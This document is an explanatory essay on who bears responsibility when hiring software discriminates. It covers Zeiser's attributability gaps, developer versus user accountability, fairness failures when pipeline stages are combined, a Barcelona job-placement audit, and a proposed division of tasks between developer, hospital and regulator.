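Zeiser distinguishes three senses of responsibility. Accountability concerns whom we may blame or punish, and usually requires that the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. Answerability is the ability to explain a decision and justify it to others. Attributability concerns whose values the decision expresses, as a lenient judge's sentences express leniency.

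One person is often responsible in all three ways, but a manager can take the blame for an employee's decision. A recruiter who relies on software they don't understand may deserve blame for carelessness, even though they can't explain the result.

Suppose the hospital's software predicts how well applicants will perform, and the developer trained it on yearly ratings from managers who disliked talkative clerks. Marta gets a low prediction, and the recruiter, who has nothing against talkative people, rejects her because of it. We can blame the hospital, but perhaps only the developer could explain the prediction, and the rejection reflects the values of managers the recruiter has never met.

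What Zeiser calls an attributability gap arises when values built into a tool significantly influence a decision and the decision-maker hasn't endorsed them. Even a description can leave such a gap, because it depends on the developer's choices. People also reveal something about themselves in how they gather facts. A careful recruiter would want to know whether the old ratings were fair to women, but one who simply accepts the score relies on the developer to have checked, and the developer may not have.

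Zeiser accepts that we rely on other people's judgements all the time, for instance when we trust a scientific study, but replies that developers make many of their choices by intuition rather than formal methods. This reply is stronger for a language model's summary than for a questionnaire with a published manual. Zeiser also treats attributability as a matter of degree and leaves open how much it matters for each kind of decision. It matters for discrimination because people at the hospital won't question an assumption they don't know about.

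### Three ways to close the gap

One remedy is to show users the values in the tool so that they can endorse or reject them, since it isn't enough for the tool to match their values by coincidence. This works well for a score that adds up 12 answers, because the recruiter can read the questions, but badly for complex models. Current methods of explaining those models can show which facts influenced a result but not whether those facts should have counted. Recruiters who find that their values differ from the tool's also need another tool to use instead.

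Users could instead adjust the tool to match their own values. Zeiser takes this idea partly from a proposal for medical AI that would recommend treatments according to what each patient cares about. In hiring, however, the recruiter adjusts the tool and the applicants live with the result. A recruiter who distrusts mothers could give more weight to unbroken employment, and the tool would then discriminate against mothers because it matched the recruiter's values.

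The remaining remedy is to give users only descriptions. Zeiser thinks this removes the most obvious problems but still leaves the developer's choices in place. The developer can combine it with the first remedy by stating what the score measures, whose ratings it predicts and whom the data left out. That would make the recruiter better able to answer for the decision. It wouldn't make the decision fair, so we still need to know who should prevent unfair decisions.

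### The user or the developer?

Many developers would hold the user solely responsible. The argument for this is that a score has no effect until somebody acts on it, and that only the hospital knows its clerk will work alone. It can also be unfair to blame the developer. Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* describes a hypothetical recruitment system that disadvantages people with a rare combination of race and gender, even though a trusted organisation has certified it as free of bias. The institute finds it hard to hold the developer responsible for such a bias, and would prefer a human to make important decisions.

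But users often lack the knowledge that would make it fair to blame them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers may keep a risk confidential, they may not know they created it, or it may arise from interactions between several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) adds that human oversight works only if the person understands the system, can weigh the moral and legal issues, and has enough time, which a recruiter with 300 applications to read by Friday does not.

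Sometimes no human considers the applicant. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process that rejects candidates below a ranking threshold before anyone sees them. The recruiter may judge the remaining candidates carefully, but this doesn't help those already rejected. We can still blame the hospital for adopting such a process, though this is a different fault from misjudging Marta.

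The alternative is to hold the developer responsible for every foreseeable use. A company that sells personality scores to recruiters can foresee that recruiters will use them to reject people, and one correction by the developer could protect applicants at all its customers. But the developer doesn't choose the job or the score needed to get it. An applicant's score for recognising emotions may be relevant to a job that involves comforting distressed relatives but not to a filing job. A developer responsible for both uses would have to supervise every customer or stop offering the score.

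The control a developer keeps also depends on how it supplies the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider this when they allocate responsibility. This is sensible, because a developer can refuse a customer if it runs a scoring service, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download.

### How harm becomes someone else's job

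If each party can point to something it doesn't control, it may conclude that the harm is somebody else's concern. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found this attitude among 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that someone outside their team should deal with it.

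Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that each team can use the others' work without knowing how it functions. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also lets people treat the consequences as outside their own part.

Participants passed responsibility along at every stage. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built machine translation demos thought biased translations were the responsibility of the client who deployed the system. Even a technical lead who worked much closer to customers, at a company that made virtual reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers kept him away from them.

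Their employers often encouraged this. One participant had no working time set aside for ethical questions, and some teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors. Others worried that raising such questions would drive customers away.

Yet some participants had more control than the pipe-maker's argument implies. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies whose it is. Customers could still build a recognition system, but it took more work. A client asked another team for "object tracking", which turned out to mean monitoring garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. The engineer who watched the videos realised that the system would record a worker on a break as doing nothing. Her team kept delaying the project until the client gave up.

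The client had given an evaluation of the workers a neutral name, and the engineer discovered what it was only because she looked at the data. Interviews with 27 people, all but one of them men, can't show how common such episodes are or how much harm they cause. But they do show that holding only the user responsible gives everyone earlier in the chain a reason not to check for hidden evaluations.

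Widder and Nafus discuss several responses, including abandoning modularity and building each system with the people it will affect. That would be slow and expensive for a hospital hiring one clerk. A more practical suggestion is for customers to question suppliers and put the answers in the contract. Before buying, the hospital could ask whose ratings the software predicts.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

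*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the user still primarily responsible. This avoids blaming a recruiter for something hidden in the training data, or a developer for a threshold it never saw.

*No One to Blame* (2026) warns that when many teams and levels of an organisation share responsibility, it can become impossible to identify anyone who must answer for a bad outcome. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment across whole supply chains, where every company can plausibly blame another. Tying responsibility to knowledge also rewards ignorance, because a developer who never tests a score on disabled people can truthfully say that it knew of no problem.

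Each problem has a partial solution. Parties should answer for what they could reasonably have found out, as well as for what they knew. They should also have separate tasks instead of shares in one task. Two people who are jointly responsible for locking a door may each leave it to the other, but if one must lock it and the other must check it, we know whom to ask when it is open.

### Should a public body set the values?

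Marta has no say in the contract between the developer and the hospital, even if both do their jobs perfectly. The best argument for public control is that decisions about people's rights shouldn't depend on what two organisations find convenient. Buddeberg argues that only a broad public debate can ensure that the interests of everyone affected count, not just those of companies or lobby groups. She builds on the work of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering such problems and for making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. Public institutions can take on some of that work, though Buddeberg thinks the rules themselves need continual re-examination.

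But a public body can discriminate too. The Dutch benefits agency treated foreign nationality as a sign of error, and its victims had nowhere else to apply for benefits. Even a fair regulator would struggle to choose one threshold that is right for every hospital, because hospitals differ in how badly a failed hire would hurt them.

The public body should therefore set limits and leave hospitals to make choices within them. It can forbid some predictions, such as who will become pregnant, and require employers to justify any test that excludes many more people from one group. Within those limits, a hospital that urgently needs clerks can accept more risk than one that doesn't. Courts and legislatures have more reason to set the threshold themselves when the state is deciding about someone's liberty, because defendants in similar cases have a strong claim to similar treatment.

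### Fair parts, unfair whole

Dividing the work creates another problem, because the combined result can be unfair even if each party does its part fairly. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this in *Fairness Under Composition* for a definition of fairness that requires people who are similar for the purpose of a decision to have similar chances.

They give the example of ten equally qualified students who all win a place at a university. Two can pay for themselves and eight need help. The financial aid office gives all ten the same chance of a full grant, say 40%. The admissions office and the financial aid office have both treated the students equally, but two students can certainly attend, while the other eight have only a 40% chance.

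The same thing can happen between a developer and a hospital. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for filing jobs, and all of them could do the work well. The software shortlists people with recent training, and the recruiter accepts only people without a gap in employment. Each condition is true of 60 men and 60 women. But many of the women with recent training retrained after a career break, so fewer women meet both conditions:

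| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have recent training | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Have no employment gap | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Meet both conditions | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

A test of either the software or the recruiter's rule on all 200 applicants would find no difference between men and women. Together, they fail the four-fifths rule badly. Changing either condition could close the gap, so it makes little sense to ask which one is unfair. The hospital combined them, and it can count who applied and who was accepted.

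Watching the recruiter at work might not reveal such a problem either. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies processes in which one stage selects a group and the next compares its members. Suppose the software gives every applicant the same chance of an interview but sends people to the recruiter in pairs, and the recruiter picks the better of each pair. If the software always pairs women rated 7 out of 10 with men rated 8, and men rated 7 with men rated 6, the women always lose and men with the same rating always win, although every comparison looks fair. Dwork and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how unfair such a process can be, even with only two stages. They also point out that people at a later stage may not know that an earlier one exists.

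A later stage can't always correct for an earlier one. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) observes that if only one or two people from a minority group reach the interview, the employer can hire at most two people from that group. The stages may also look for different things. Someone who judges résumés fairly can still reject an applicant who would do the job well but never learned to write a good résumé.

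### When nobody can see the whole process

Checking the final result is necessary, but a single total can hide a lot. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a job-placement service run by Barcelona's city council. The service's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

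Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which isn't a significant difference. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the service shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The records included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people in that age group make up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

Galdón-Clavell couldn't determine the cause. TalentClue wouldn't disclose how it matches candidates to jobs. The analysts kept no record of their search terms or of whether they had used the platform's filters for sex and age, and the service didn't systematically collect employers' decisions. The data also didn't include candidates' skills and experience, so real differences in qualifications may explain some of the gaps. The audit therefore doesn't prove discrimination, but it shows that a public agency can run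 a hiring service for years without being able to find out whether the service discriminates.

Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which carries out such audits, and so has an interest in recommending more of them. But the case for repeated checks is good. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the other. Checking each stage also helps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) suggests asking whether recruiters override the software equally often for different groups.

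### Who should do what for Marta

These arguments support a division of tasks between the developer, the hospital and a public regulator:

| Task | Who should be responsible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target, meaning what the software predicts or measures | The hospital, from options that the developer has explained and the law allows | The hospital knows the job, and a decision can express its values only if it has endorsed the target |
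| Word the output | The developer | It controls the words and knows what the score really measures |
| Set the threshold | A named manager at the hospital, within legal limits | Hospitals differ in what a mistake costs them, and nobody may ever look at the applicants below the line |
| Measure outcomes by group | The hospital, using information that the developer must supply, with the regulator able to check | Fair parts can produce an unfair whole, and the hospital can see both who applied and who got the job |
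| Stop the use | The hospital for its own jobs, the developer for its customers, and the regulator for either | Each can prevent harm that the others have missed or prefer to ignore |

Naming a manager achieves little if the manager only signs a form. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that whoever approves a decision or policy needs to know the relevant uncertainties and have a real opportunity to change or refuse it. A manager who approves the threshold therefore needs to see how many people from each group would fall below it and be free to choose another. If the software comes with a default cut-off of 70 and nobody at the hospital reconsiders it, the developer has in practice made the hospital's choice and should share the blame.

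Marta should be able to take her complaint to the hospital, since she applied there and may never have heard of the developer. Suppose the hospital then discovers that the software learned from managers who disliked talkative clerks. If the developer concealed this, the hospital should reconsider her application and raise the matter with the developer. If the developer disclosed it and the hospital bought the software anyway, the hospital adopted those managers' values and has to defend them.
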